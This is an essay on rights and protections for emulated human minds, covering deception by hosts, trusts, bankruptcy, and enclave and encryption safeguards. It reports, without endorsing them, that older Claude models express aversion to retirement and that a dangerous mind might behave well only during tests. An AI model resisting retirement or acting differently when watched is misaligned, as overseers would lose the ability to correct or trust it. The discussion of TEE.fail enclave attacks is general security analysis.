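The short story "Lena" (2021), by the British writer Sam Hughes under the pen name qntm, takes the form of an encyclopedia article about the first brain scan that can run as a program, taken in 2031 from a neurology graduate named Miguel Acevedo. Users tell new copies that it is 2033, because copies cooperate best when they believe this. An earlier date makes them suspicious of the advanced technology, and a much later one makes them ask awkward questions. Users also say that the original Acevedo is enjoying his retirement, because copies who learn of his death become reluctant to work. Copies assigned to menial jobs begin to rebel after a few hundred hours. Acevedo comes to regret the upload and wants every copy deleted, but courts have ruled that he can't control how people use his brain image.

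The title refers to Lena Forsén, whose 1972 *Playboy* photograph became a standard test image for computer engineers. She agreed to pose for a magazine, but not to have her picture used in research papers for decades. She later said it was time for her to retire from tech, and in 2024 the IEEE Computer Society stopped accepting papers that contained the picture.

Bradley and Saad imagine a similar trick. Emma does her best bureaucratic work when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation, so the company keeps returning her to that state. Both examples are invented and can't show how real hosts would behave, but anyone who controlled a mind's surroundings and saved states could use these methods.

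A host should have to tell an instance the truth about the date, its legal status, whether the original is alive, and which of the people it meets are real. An instance could still choose to live in a simulated ancient Rome, as long as it could ask for the real date and leave. The best argument for an exception is safety. According to Bradley and Saad, engineers have a reason to deceive a new mind about whether anyone is testing it, because a dangerous mind might behave well only during tests. That reason is weaker for a faithful copy of an ordinary adult, whose work can be checked without deceiving it about when it is living, just as a bank checks its cashiers' tills.

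The law should also forbid resets that erase a refusal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a right to leave certain conditions permanently, and a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded. Suppose small differences in an instance's first hour give it a 1 per cent chance of accepting a bad job. If a host restarts it from the same saved state 300 times, the chance of at least one acceptance is about 95 per cent, and the host could then truthfully say that the instance it employs agreed. A refusal should therefore apply to every state saved before it, for the same job on the same terms. A host that has to restore an instance after a crash should tell the instance about any refusal it has forgotten.

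Isolation would be a severe punishment that a host could easily impose. The UN's Nelson Mandela Rules for prisons prohibit solitary confinement for more than 15 consecutive days. An instance running at a thousand times human speed would experience 15 days in under 22 minutes, so isolation rules, like emergency guardianship orders, need to measure time as the instance experiences it.

Slowing an instance also harms it, because at a thousandth of human speed it would miss nearly three years of the outside world for every day it experienced. Sandberg asked in Gizmodo whether an emulation has a right to live in real time. A full right could be expensive, and slow running gives a refuge to instances that can't find acceptable work. It would be better to let a host slow an instance only with its consent, or for unpaid bills under terms it agreed to in advance. A host should never slow an instance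 for refusing a task or speaking to a lawyer.

Paid persuasion would be harder for an instance to notice than for a human worker. Some industrial employers paid workers in tokens that only the company shop accepted, and Britain's Truck Act of 1831 required many of them to pay in coin. A host could control the shop, the street outside and the friendly neighbour who recommends working late. Characters who speak for the host or an advertiser should always identify themselves, and nobody should be able to buy the opinions of a character who poses as a friend. Bostrom and Shulman suggest "guardian AIs" to protect humans from extremely persuasive machines. An instance could use one too, provided its host had not chosen it.

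Finally, an instance needs a way to refuse work and to reach the outside world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes that all sentient digital minds must be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and express a desire to leave. A host could use the "good reasons" condition to reject every refusal, whereas human employees can usually quit for any reason or none. Expressing a desire to leave achieves little unless someone must act on it, so the message should go to an outsider and oblige the host to stop the work. American law has some precedent for limiting what a private owner can shut out. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a company that owned an entire town could not have a Jehovah's Witness punished for distributing leaflets there.

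### Rules that consent cannot waive

If an instance could sign these protections away, a host would look for people willing to sign. Some rules must therefore apply whatever the instance agrees to, and the traditional justification for such rules is dignity. Kant held that persons have dignity and, unlike things with a price, cannot be replaced by an equivalent. Having another copy do the same job does not compensate the copy that the host deletes, though a host with 1,000 copies may see them as interchangeable.

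A French case shows both the appeal of restricting work to protect dignity and the harm this can do to the worker. Manuel Wackenheim, who had dwarfism, earned money by letting nightclub customers throw him onto an airbed. In 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge banned the event. Wackenheim objected that he had consented, that the work was safe, and that there was no dignity in being unemployed. France's highest administrative court upheld the ban in 1995, ruling that public order includes respect for human dignity. In 2002 the UN Human Rights Committee found that the ban did not discriminate against him.

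The obvious objection to such rules is that they are paternalistic. It would be inconsistent to say that a competent emulated adult needs no guardian and then forbid it to accept work it has considered carefully. Dignity is also so vague that a majority could use it to ban anything it finds distasteful. Bans do the most harm to people with few other ways to earn a living.

I think these objections work against some rules but not others. Mill opposed paternalism but still rejected slavery contracts. A right to quit, honest information about the date and a private way to contact the outside keep an instance's later choices open while leaving it free to decide how to live. Rules against binding copies in advance protect other people.

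Limits on hours are harder to justify this way, because a competent person might enjoy an 80-hour week. The better argument for them is competition. European Union law limits the average working week to 48 hours but lets member states allow individual workers to opt out. For emulated minds, an opt-out would defeat the limit, because a host could copy the first person who took it. The law could allow an instance to opt out only while no other copies of her were working, so that she could work long hours but a host could not fill its workforce with copies who had opted out.

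In the remaining cases, one informed instance agrees to something degrading and nobody else is worse off. Dignity is then the only ground for a ban, and legislators should be slow to use it. Bostrom and Shulman note that people could object on grounds of dignity or symbolism even to the mere appearance of deliberate suffering. If emulations turned out to feel nothing, this objection might still justify stopping a company from selling scenes in which customers torment a likeness of a dead woman, but it would not justify limiting the likeness's working hours.

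### Pay held in trust

A right to quit is more useful to someone with savings. Jackie Coogan became famous as a child in Charlie Chaplin's *The Kid* (1921) and earned millions of dollars, but found as an adult that his mother and stepfather had spent most of the money. He sued in 1938 and recovered about $126,000. The next year, California passed a law to protect child performers. The law now generally requires employers to pay 15 per cent of a child's gross earnings into a trust account that stays locked until the child turns 18.

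A similar rule could give an instance the means to leave. At a wage of $100 a year, 15 per cent would be $15, enough to run slowly for 1,500 years at a cent a year. At a wage of $11, 15 per cent would be $1.65, but deducting it would leave the instance with less than the $10 a year it needs to run at full speed. The employer should therefore pay the contribution on top of the wage. Even one year's contribution would then cover 165 years of slow running.

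Bradley and Saad warn that paying the market rate into an account would not make Emma's work fair, since she has had no adequate chance to look for other work, probably hasn't given informed consent, and can't readily use the money. A child performer's trust delays access because the child is too young to manage a fortune, but an emulated adult should be able to spend her money whenever she wants to refuse a job, hire a lawyer or move to another host. The trustee should delay only payments to her present host, which might otherwise raise its prices until it had recovered everything it had paid in.

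## Should an emulated mind own the machine it runs on?

An instance with savings could try to escape its host by buying a computer of its own. Sandberg suggested something close to this in 2014, in a short proposal that Chomanski quotes. It has three parts:

1. The law should require strict privacy protection for emulated minds.
2. Emulated minds should have legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, "since it is in a sense their physical bodies".
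3. Technical safeguards might help, such as encrypted simulation or tamper-resistant hardware built for the purpose.

Privacy rules alone would not stop a host from selling the computer or switching it off, so an instance also needs some right over the hardware. The technical safeguards protect against hosts that ignore the law. Sandberg offers legal protection and ownership as alternatives, but they would work quite differently.

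### Is the hardware a body?

The law treats a person's body differently from property such as a car. Nobody can mortgage a lung or lose one to a debt collector, and someone who damages a lung has injured a person. An instance that merely owned its server would have none of this protection. It could pledge the server as security for a loan, and a creditor could ask a court to seize it. If the hardware is a body, the law should also put it beyond the reach of creditors and treat sabotage as an injury. Bankruptcy law already gives humans a weaker form of protection by letting debtors keep some basic property, such as the tools of their trade.

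The comparison between hardware and a body is weaker in a data centre. Software there might spread one instance across thousands of processors and give some of them to another customer a minute later. No fixed set of chips would be that instance's body, and losing any one chip would hardly matter. The instance would always need enough computing capacity and a safe mind state, so a right to those would protect it better than ownership of particular chips. Early instances probably could not afford their own hardware either.

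### What ownership would add

Many firms already keep their own servers in someone else's building, an arrangement called colocation. A firm that rents computing time has only a promise of service, and usually gets money if the host breaks that promise. A firm that owns the server can forbid the host to open it, lend it out or borrow against it, and can take it elsewhere. An emulated mind with the same rights over its server would be harder to sell along with the building.

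It would still depend on other people for several things:

- *Power.* An owned server stops as soon as someone cuts the electricity. Many American states restrict utilities from disconnecting homes where someone depends on medical equipment, and a similar rule could make a data centre keep an instance powered until another host takes it.
- *Repairs.* Parts wear out, and an instance can't replace its own memory boards. It would have to let a technician open the machine, which gives the technician the access that ownership was supposed to prevent.
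- *Premises.* A landlord can end a lease, and colocation contracts often let the operator keep a customer's equipment until the customer pays.
- *Network access.* An instance with power but no connection would be in solitary confinement on its own computer.

Buying the hardware would not include a licence for the simulation program, so an instance could own a computer on which it had no right to run. An owner would also have to keep intruders out. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) think openly shared emulation technology would be safer if the computers can be kept secure, but possibly more dangerous if insecurity is "deep and unavoidable".

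### Four ways to hold the machine

An instance could own the machine itself, or someone else could own it under rules that protect the instance.

| Arrangement | Who may lawfully switch the machine off | If the instance is not a legal person |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ownership | The instance, though the building's operator may cut the power if the contract allows it | Fails, because the instance cannot own anything |
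| Trust | The trustee, within the terms of the trust | Can work if someone else may enforce the trust |
| Company controlled for the instance's benefit | The company's managers | The company can own the machine, but the instance cannot make the managers serve it |
| Regulated hosting contract with a right to move | The host, but only for reasons and with notice that the law allows | Works only if a trustee, company or regulator can enforce it |

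Owning its machine directly gives an instance the most control, but is useless until the law recognises the instance as a person. If the host owned the instance, the host would presumably own whatever the instance bought.

A trust would keep the machine away from the host, but American trust law is awkward for a beneficiary that isn't a person. The Uniform Trust Code allows trusts for a purpose rather than a person, but limits them to 21 years unless a state has chosen another period. Courts can also shrink a trust that holds more than its purpose needs. The hotel owner Leona Helmsley left $12 million in trust for her dog, and a New York judge cut it to $2 million in 2008. A judge who regarded an instance as a program might think $500,000 was far too much to keep it running.

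Company law is more flexible. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* recounts Shawn Bayern's argument that an autonomous system could in theory set up a limited liability company in the United States, because the rules for forming one don't explicitly require human agency. Lynn LoPucki replied that the law should prevent such companies because they would help people evade responsibility and commit crimes. An instance might avoid this dispute by asking humans to manage a company on its behalf. But then the managers could switch the instance off, and someone would need the power to sue them if they did so wrongly.

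The company would also have its own debts. If it owned the mind state as well as the machine, its creditors could try to take both. It should therefore own only the hardware and have no power to borrow. The same article describes a proposal by Okuno and Okuno for a master company in which legally separate divisions, each with its own assets and liabilities, handle different uses of an AI model. When there are many instances, each could have its own division, and one instance's debts should then not cause another to lose its computer.

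Alexander and colleagues distinguish a river from its legal person, and the same distinction applies to an emulated mind and a company set up to serve it. The company could go on existing, with its bank account intact, after its managers had deleted the instance it was meant to serve.

A regulated hosting contract would leave the host as owner but make the instance easier to move. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is a useful precedent. It lets customers leave a cloud provider on no more than two months' notice, after which the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. But customers have no right to export the provider's trade secrets, so a law for emulated minds should prevent hosts from claiming that the mind state is one.

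Thirty days could be a tight limit for transferring a mind state. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model would need one to three petabytes of memory. If a mind state were that size, sending it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take 9 to 28 days. The instance could keep running for most of that time. The old host would pause it only to send the latest changes, and the new host would then start it. An independent inspector would check that it was working before the old host erased its copy.

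If the law treats an instance as property, the best arrangement is probably a trust that owns the mind state and rents computing capacity from a regulated host. The trustee can sign contracts, which the instance can't, and can move the instance if the host behaves badly. Once an instance is a legal person, it could hold the contract itself. It might still prefer to own its computer, but a dependable right to move would protect it from a bad host for less money.

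### How much money would an instance need?

Owning or renting a machine costs money every year, so a trust needs an endowment, like the one that should accompany each new copy. If an instance costs C a year to run and the fund earns a return of r after inflation, the endowment must be C ÷ r. Suppose C is $10,000, far more than Hanson's $10 because hardware is not yet that cheap. Running the instance twice as fast or adding a second copy would roughly double that cost.

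| What the trust supports | Endowment at 3% | Endowment at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| One instance at normal speed | $333,000 | $500,000 |
| One instance at double speed | $667,000 | $1 million |
| One instance at ten times normal speed | $3.33 million | $5 million |
| Two instances at normal speed | $667,000 | $1 million |

Bostrom and Shulman treat experienced time as proportional to computing speed. The cost rises in roughly the same proportion, so a faster instance experiences more each calendar year but pays about the same for each year it experiences. Investment returns, however, depend on calendar time. A fund that grows by 3 per cent a calendar year grows by only 0.3 per cent for each year experienced by an instance running at ten times normal speed, so the fund must be ten times larger to support it.

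Small mistakes in funding could be fatal to an emulated mind. If a trust with $333,000 expects to earn 3 per cent a year but earns 2, and keeps spending $10,000 a year, the money runs out after about 55 years. If it earns 3 per cent but someone adds a copy without funding it, the money lasts about 23 years. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes that software can be copied easily and quickly when hardware is available. A host could therefore use up a trust's money in an afternoon by running many copies. The trust should pay only for instances named in its terms.

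If running costs fell by 5 per cent a year, the endowment needed at a 3 per cent return would fall to $10,000 ÷ 0.08, or $125,000. But cheaper processors would not necessarily bring cheaper electricity or rent, and an owner must keep buying new machines. A $30,000 computer that lasts five years costs $6,000 a year to replace, which would leave only $4,000 of the $10,000 for everything else.

When money runs short, the trustee could slow the instance down, but storage costs the same at any speed. The cheapest cloud archives charge about $1 a month per terabyte, so storing a one-petabyte mind state would cost about $12,000 a year, more than the whole budget in this example. Better compression and cheaper storage may change that, but a promise to keep someone "at almost no cost" should account for storage costs.

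Some instances would never earn enough to cover their running costs. Sandberg, quoted by BioEdge, worries about a large number of emulation "patients" who need significant resources, have no realistic chance of a cure and may not be switched off if doing the same to a human in their condition would be forbidden. An endowment protects such patients only if someone funds it before they are started.

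### What cryonics patients have tried

People who arrange to have their bodies frozen after death, in the hope of being revived, have already had to plan how to pay for their long-term upkeep. Pay-as-you-go funding worked badly in the 1970s, when bodies in a vault at Chatsworth, California, thawed after some relatives stopped paying. Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, now takes payment in advance and keeps part of it in a separate trust for long-term care.

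Christopher Sega, whose advice on trusts appears in the Terasem Movement journal, explains that the traditional rule against perpetuities stops people from controlling property long after they die. Some states have abolished the rule. Florida allowed 360 years when he wrote and has since extended the limit to 1,000. Sega also asks who would own the money after a person is revived. If the revived person is the same person, she might have a claim to her old property. If her personality has changed greatly, she may be more like an heir whose right to the money begins when she is revived. If she is someone new, neither argument supports a claim.

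An original could avoid this argument by leaving the money to "any instance run from my brain scan" rather than to "me", and by saying how copies should share it. Relying on heirs to return an inheritance would be risky. Sega compares revival to the return of a missing person whom a court has presumed dead, and gives an example in which someone who reappears after more than five years cannot recover her property.

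An instance whose trust runs out of money can be paused and restarted if its mind state is safe, whereas a frozen body that thaws is lost. Unlike a frozen body, though, an instance can be put to work. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains, notes the worry that whoever controls the operating system might not have the emulated person's interests at heart. It adds that this might be more concerning to someone who believes the emulation would really be them.

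### What do AI companies promise their retired models?

No company hosts an emulated mind, but AI developers' promises give some evidence of what hosts might promise. Today's AI models are not emulations, and nobody knows whether they have interests. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) of every model it had released publicly or used significantly inside the company. The promise lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Anthropic also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record their preferences. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* says these steps went beyond anything its author had seen at other AI labs.

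Keeping a model's weights is different from keeping the model running. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a retired model is no longer available and requests to it fail. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. But paying subscribers can still use it and others can request access, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, which adds that Anthropic has made no similar commitment for future models. The company says running costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it offers. It doesn't promise to do what a model asks for in its retirement interview.

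Critics want more than a promise to preserve model weights. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that many older Claude models express strong aversion to their retirement, and suspects that newer ones object less because they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. Neither pattern settles much, because a model's statements about itself are weak evidence of what, if anything, it feels. *Model Weight Preservation is not enough* argues that saved weights don't preserve individual instances, a point that applies more clearly to emulated minds. A host could keep a similar promise by saving Ruth's original scan, but if it deleted the instance that had lived for ten years since, Ruth would lose those years.

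Anthropic calls its promise "a small and low-cost first step". Making the same promise to emulated minds would cost more, because a large language model's weights may take up a few terabytes, while a mind state might take up a thousand times as much.

Nobody has a clear right to enforce the promise to preserve weights either. A model cannot sue. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but it doesn't have to, and it could not restore erased weights. *Model weight preservation* considers the commitment a good precedent but a weaker direct protection than it first seems. The host of an emulated mind could make such a promise binding by signing it with an independent trustee and giving the trustee a copy of the mind state. Even then, a promise that lasts for the lifetime of the company would end when the company did, which is when an instance would most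 need it.

### What happens when the host goes bankrupt?

In the United States, a hosting company's bankruptcy filing automatically stops most creditors from seizing its assets. This would protect an instance at first, because a lender could not carry off the server. But the same rule stops other people from removing property in the company's possession without the court's permission, so a trustee who owned a server in the company's building might have to ask a judge before collecting it.

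The instance would also need the service to continue. A power company can't cut off a customer just for going bankrupt, but in a reorganisation it can if the customer hasn't given adequate assurance of future payment within 30 days. Data centres have run into trouble in less time than that. When the British IT company 2e2 collapsed in 2013, its administrators asked data-centre customers for nearly £1 million to keep the service running, and warned that returning everyone's data could take up to 16 weeks.

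A hosting contract might not survive the host's bankruptcy. A bankrupt company can usually reject contracts it no longer wants to perform, and the customer then joins the other unsecured creditors in claiming damages. If those creditors receive 5 cents on the dollar, a claim for a year's running costs of $10,000 would bring in $500, enough to run the mind for about 18 days.

The mind state could be one of the host's most valuable assets. If the host owned it, a lender might have a claim on it, or the court could approve its sale to the highest bidder free of most earlier claims. Property that a company holds in trust for someone else generally doesn't go to the company's creditors. These risks are a better reason to put the mind state in trust than to buy the server, since hardware is replaceable.

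### 23andMe's customers and their data

The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in Missouri in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. The company had disclosed in its privacy policy that it might sell their data in a bankruptcy. Buyers mainly wanted the database, and more than two dozen states went to court to stop the company from selling it without customers' consent.

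Under American bankruptcy law, when a sale of personal data would conflict with the company's privacy policy, the court must have an independent consumer privacy ombudsman appointed before it can approve the sale. The ombudsman advises the judge about the risks to customers but cannot veto the sale. In this case the ombudsman, law professor Neil Richards, recommended asking customers for separate consent.

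Regeneron, a drug company, won the first auction with a bid of $256 million. A non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, then offered $305 million, and Judge Brian Walsh approved that sale in June without requiring each customer to opt in. The buyer agreed to keep the existing privacy policies, let customers delete their data and set up a privacy advisory board. By then, about 1.9 million people had asked 23andMe to delete their data.

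The ombudsman represented customers independently, and the buyer accepted conditions that an ordinary buyer might have refused. But these protections would work poorly for an emulated mind. Deletion, the customers' main way out, would kill an instance that had no other copy. A genetic database can sit unused for three months while lawyers argue, but an instance would lose those months if the power went off. The ombudsman rule covers information that people provide to get something for personal, family or household use, so it would probably exclude an instance that worked for its host.

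Hospital bankruptcies offer a better model. The court normally appoints a patient care ombudsman to monitor the quality of care. If the hospital is closing, the trustee must make reasonable efforts to transfer patients to a suitable hospital nearby, and the cost of moving them takes priority over ordinary unsecured debts. An instance needs the same kind of transfer, but its new host would not have to be nearby.

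Priority is worth little if lenders have a claim on everything the host owns. Regulators should therefore make each host deposit money in advance, beyond the reach of its creditors, to pay for running its instances until they move. At $10,000 a year, three months would cost $2,500 per instance, so a host with 10,000 instances would have to set aside $25 million, plus the cost of moving them. The host would probably pass this cost on to its instances or their employers, but collecting the money after the host failed would be much harder.

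## Can encryption and secure hardware keep the machine's owner out?

A deposit can pay for an instance's move, but it can't stop the host from secretly copying the mind state first. Sandberg suggested encrypted simulation or tamper-resistant hardware, which might prevent this, but only if it worked against a host that owns the building, employs the technicians and can open the machine.

An instance would need four kinds of protection from such a host:

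1. *Secrecy.* The host can't read the mind state, or the thoughts and private messages of the running instance.
2. *Integrity.* The host can't alter the computation or the instance's inputs without someone noticing.
3. *Control over copies.* The host can't start a second instance, or restart an old one, without permission.
4. *Continued running.* The host can't stop the instance or starve it of computing time.

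A technique can provide one of these protections without the others. For example, someone who can't read a diary written in code can still photocopy or burn it.

### From a key in the chip to evidence outside

Encrypting a stored mind state is cheap and reliable. Running it is harder, because a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever controls the machine can then read the data from memory. A trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, is a part of the processor designed to hide its contents from the machine's operator. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how enclaves work on current Intel processors and on NVIDIA's GPUs, the chips that do much of today's AI computing. A trustee who held the key to an encrypted mind state could use such an enclave like this:

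1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and issues certificates that let outsiders check the chip's signatures.
2. The host starts an enclave and loads the emulation program. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program, called a measurement, which would change if anyone altered a single character.
3. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that the host's operating system never has. The hardware also detects tampering with that memory.
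4. The trustee sends the machine a random number. The chip returns a signed report containing that number, which shows that the report is new, and the fingerprint. This is remote attestation.
5. The trustee checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, and the fingerprint against that of a program that independent experts have examined. The GPU supplies a report of its own, which the trustee also checks.
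6. If everything matches, the trustee sends the key to the mind state over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

When this works, it provides secrecy and a good deal of integrity. But attestation only identifies the program that was loaded. If the approved program included a command for interrogating the instance, the attestation report would still be genuine. The fingerprint also covers only what the chip loaded at launch, so a host could still send the instance a false date over the network. To prevent this, outsiders would have to sign the messages and news they send, and the instance would need a trustworthy way to check the signatures. The instance couldn't do all the checking alone, because a host that had put it in a fake environment could fake the results too.

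### What enclaves cost

Enclaves can now run with so little loss of performance that a host could hardly refuse them on grounds of expense. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that running language models in enclaves on ordinary processors reduced throughput by under 10 per cent and increased latency by under 20 per cent. On NVIDIA's H100 GPU, throughput fell by 4 to 8 per cent. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, measured a loss of 1 to 3 per cent on the newer B200 with well-configured software, but 30 to 40 per cent with some standard set-ups.

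*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a worse result from a test on a rented cloud machine. Without protection, the same hardware produced 17.7 per cent more text per second with one model and 21.1 per cent more with a larger one. If protection slowed an emulation as much as it slowed the larger model, it would add about $2,100 to an annual running cost of $10,000.

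All these tests used language models that fit in a single machine. A human-scale emulation might need thousands of processors that constantly exchange signals, and Asad and Grunseid found that the overhead comes from communication rather than computing. When they trained a model across eight GPUs, the overhead was 10 to 13 per cent, all of it from encrypted traffic between the chips. They didn't measure traffic between separate machines, so their figure of 1 to 3 per cent is probably too low for an emulation.

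### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as cheap and simple, and reports that it defeats the latest enclaves from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. The attacker needs both physical access and control of the operating system, a combination that a host has but most thieves would not.

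In these experiments, the researchers broke secrecy by extracting private signing keys from a protected machine, according to The Hacker News (2025). They also broke attestation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, reports that they forged an Intel attestation report with nonsensical measurements and that it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. A trustee who believed a forged report would send the decryption key to an unprotected machine, and the host could then read, edit and copy the mind state. One such mistake would be enough to expose the mind, because the trustee couldn't take the key back.

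Intel and AMD both replied that they do not promise their enclaves will resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. According to the forum post, Intel cannot fix the weakness by updating the processor's internal code. Manufacturers sometimes protect against more than they have promised. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces updates from December 2025 against a different attack, even though that attack also requires physical access and is outside what the company promises to resist.

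The manufacturers' position excludes the most important attacker for an emulated mind, the machine's owner, though it is reasonable for a cloud customer who mainly fears hackers and other customers. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research, but this is only mildly reassuring, because an owner who attacked their own machine might leave nothing for outsiders to find.

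Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware reports that a flaw in AMD's server processors, described in a 2026 research paper, let a malicious host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports.

Hardware built for the purpose, as Sandberg suggested, might do better. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in sealed modules that erase the keys if someone opens the case. But those modules are small, and the hardware running an emulation might fill a room. An instance whose only key was in such a module would be lost if an earthquake or a technician's mistake triggered the erasure.

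### Computing without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption avoids the need to trust the chip. The host computes on encrypted data and gets an encrypted answer that only the key holder can read. Dragonsphere Report's *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021), a blog post by a self-described beginner, considers using it to protect emulations.

A toy version shows how this is possible. Suppose the trustee's secret key is 101, and she encrypts a number by adding a random multiple of 101 to it. She might turn 4 into 4 + 7 × 101 = 711, and 5 into 5 + 3 × 101 = 308. The host sees only 711 and 308, adds them and returns 1,019. The trustee divides by 101 and keeps the remainder, which is 9. Multiplication works too, since 711 × 308 = 218,988, which leaves a remainder of 20. The method works as long as the true answer is below 101.

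This version is easy to break. A host that learned what the two numbers stood for could subtract those values, 4 and 5, to get 707 and 303, whose largest common factor is the key. Real schemes prevent this by adding a small random error to each encrypted number. The errors grow as the computer calculates, so it must regularly refresh the numbers in a slow step called bootstrapping.

Many encryption schemes suited to large models can only add and multiply, so they cannot directly compute whether a simulated neuron's input has crossed its firing threshold. Engineers have to approximate such functions using additions and multiplications. Nobody knows how much approximation an emulation could tolerate before it stopped thinking as the original would.

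Homomorphic encryption is also slow. *FHECore* (2026) reports a slowdown of 100 to 100,000 times, even for simple functions. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) needed just under 100 seconds on a GPU to produce one token (a word or part of a word) with an 8-billion-parameter language model. In the test by Wang and colleagues, an unencrypted model of similar size produced 28.5 tokens a second for each user. The hardware and models differ, but the comparison suggests a slowdown of nearly 3,000 times. The difference in machine time per token is larger, because the unencrypted machine was serving many users at once.

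Homomorphic encryption is improving quickly. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports processing a 128-token prompt in 366 seconds on one H100. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a different method on a similar task, reports 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Eight times the hardware gave less than four times the speed, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to run an emulation across thousands of chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel's experimental Heracles chip does homomorphic arithmetic 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Intel server processor. Both chips were working on encrypted data, so this doesn't mean that encrypted computing is now as fast as ordinary computing.

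A slowdown would make an emulated mind take more calendar time to live through the same experiences. The table is based on hardware that costs $10,000 a year and would run the mind at human speed without encryption.

| Slowdown | Calendar time for one subjective day | Cost of one subjective year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 100 days | $1 million |
| 1,000 times | 2.7 years | $10 million |
| 10,000 times | 27 years | $100 million |
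| 100,000 times | 274 years | $1 billion |

Homomorphic encryption that slows an instance to a thousandth of normal speed saves none of its computing costs, whereas an instance that retires at that speed saves nearly all of them. Faster hardware would help only partly. If computers could run an unencrypted mind at a thousand times human speed, as Hanson expects, an encrypted mind might run at about human speed. But an unencrypted competitor could do a thousand days' work in the time the encrypted mind took to do one, at the same cost, so few employers would choose the encrypted worker unless the law made them.

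Even these figures may understate the problem, because the systems that Fan and Yu tested hide the user's text but let the host see the whole model. For an emulated mind, the model itself must be kept secret, and multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by a visible one. Memory would be another obstacle. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rosemary* that leading homomorphic systems spend 71 to 85 per cent of their time moving data between storage and processors. A mind state of a petabyte or more would be far larger than anything these systems have handled, and encryption would make it larger still.

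Homomorphic encryption would provide excellent secrecy from the host, but Chrapek and colleagues point out that it does not by itself ensure integrity. Fan and colleagues assume a host that is curious but follows the rules. A host that broke the rules could run the wrong calculation and return a properly encrypted but false result. It could also duplicate the encrypted mind state and run 1,000 copies without being able to read them. The host would gain little because it couldn't use the copies' work, but if encrypted emulations are conscious, there would be 1,000 more people on its machines.

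Whoever holds the key could still read everything, so encryption would only move that power from the host to the trustee. An instance could guard against one dishonest trustee by splitting the key among several people.

### Splitting a mind among several hosts

The mind state can also be divided so that several hosts run an instance together and none of them can read it. Suppose one number in the mind state is 7. A trustee gives 58 to host A and 49 to host B. Sums keep only their last two digits, so 58 + 49 = 107 counts as 7. Each share looks random on its own. To add 5, the trustee splits it into 31 for host A and 74 for host B. Host A computes 58 + 31 = 89, and host B computes 49 + 74 = 123, which counts as 23. Their results add up to 112, which counts as 12, the right answer.

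The hosts can add numbers without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply or compare them, and a brain model does both constantly. If an emulation advanced in steps of one millisecond and each step required even one message and reply, a 50-millisecond round trip between distant cities would make it run at least 50 times slower than real time. Moving the hosts into the same building would remove most of the delay but make it easier for one owner, burglar or government to get every share.

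If hosts A and B collude, they can combine their shares, rebuild the mind state and run a private copy while the official instance carries on as usual, unaware of the copy. Yu and colleagues give the need for parties who don't collude as one reason to prefer homomorphic encryption.

Adding hosts makes collusion harder but can make the instance easier to stop. If any three of five hosts can rebuild the mind state, two dishonest hosts learn nothing and the instance can survive two failures, but three hosts could steal the mind or stop it. If all five hosts are needed, a thief must corrupt every one, but any host can stop the instance by leaving. The hosts would also need separate owners, since five subsidiaries of one company would count as a single host.

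Splitting only the decryption key would take much less computation. A guardian, a court and a protection agency could each hold a share, and two of them would have to agree before anyone could start the stored mind. This protects a backup well, but once the key is inside a running machine, secrecy again depends on that machine.

### Old states and extra copies

Encryption does not stop a host from restoring an old saved state, because the old encrypted file is still valid. If an instance refused a job on Tuesday, the host could switch it off, load Monday's file without reading it, and ask again.

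Enclaves don't solve this either. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) explains that an enclave protects a program only while the program is running, so once the power is off, someone can replace its stored state with an older version without being detected. *Chimera* (2026) confirms that enclaves still lack a guarantee against such replacement.

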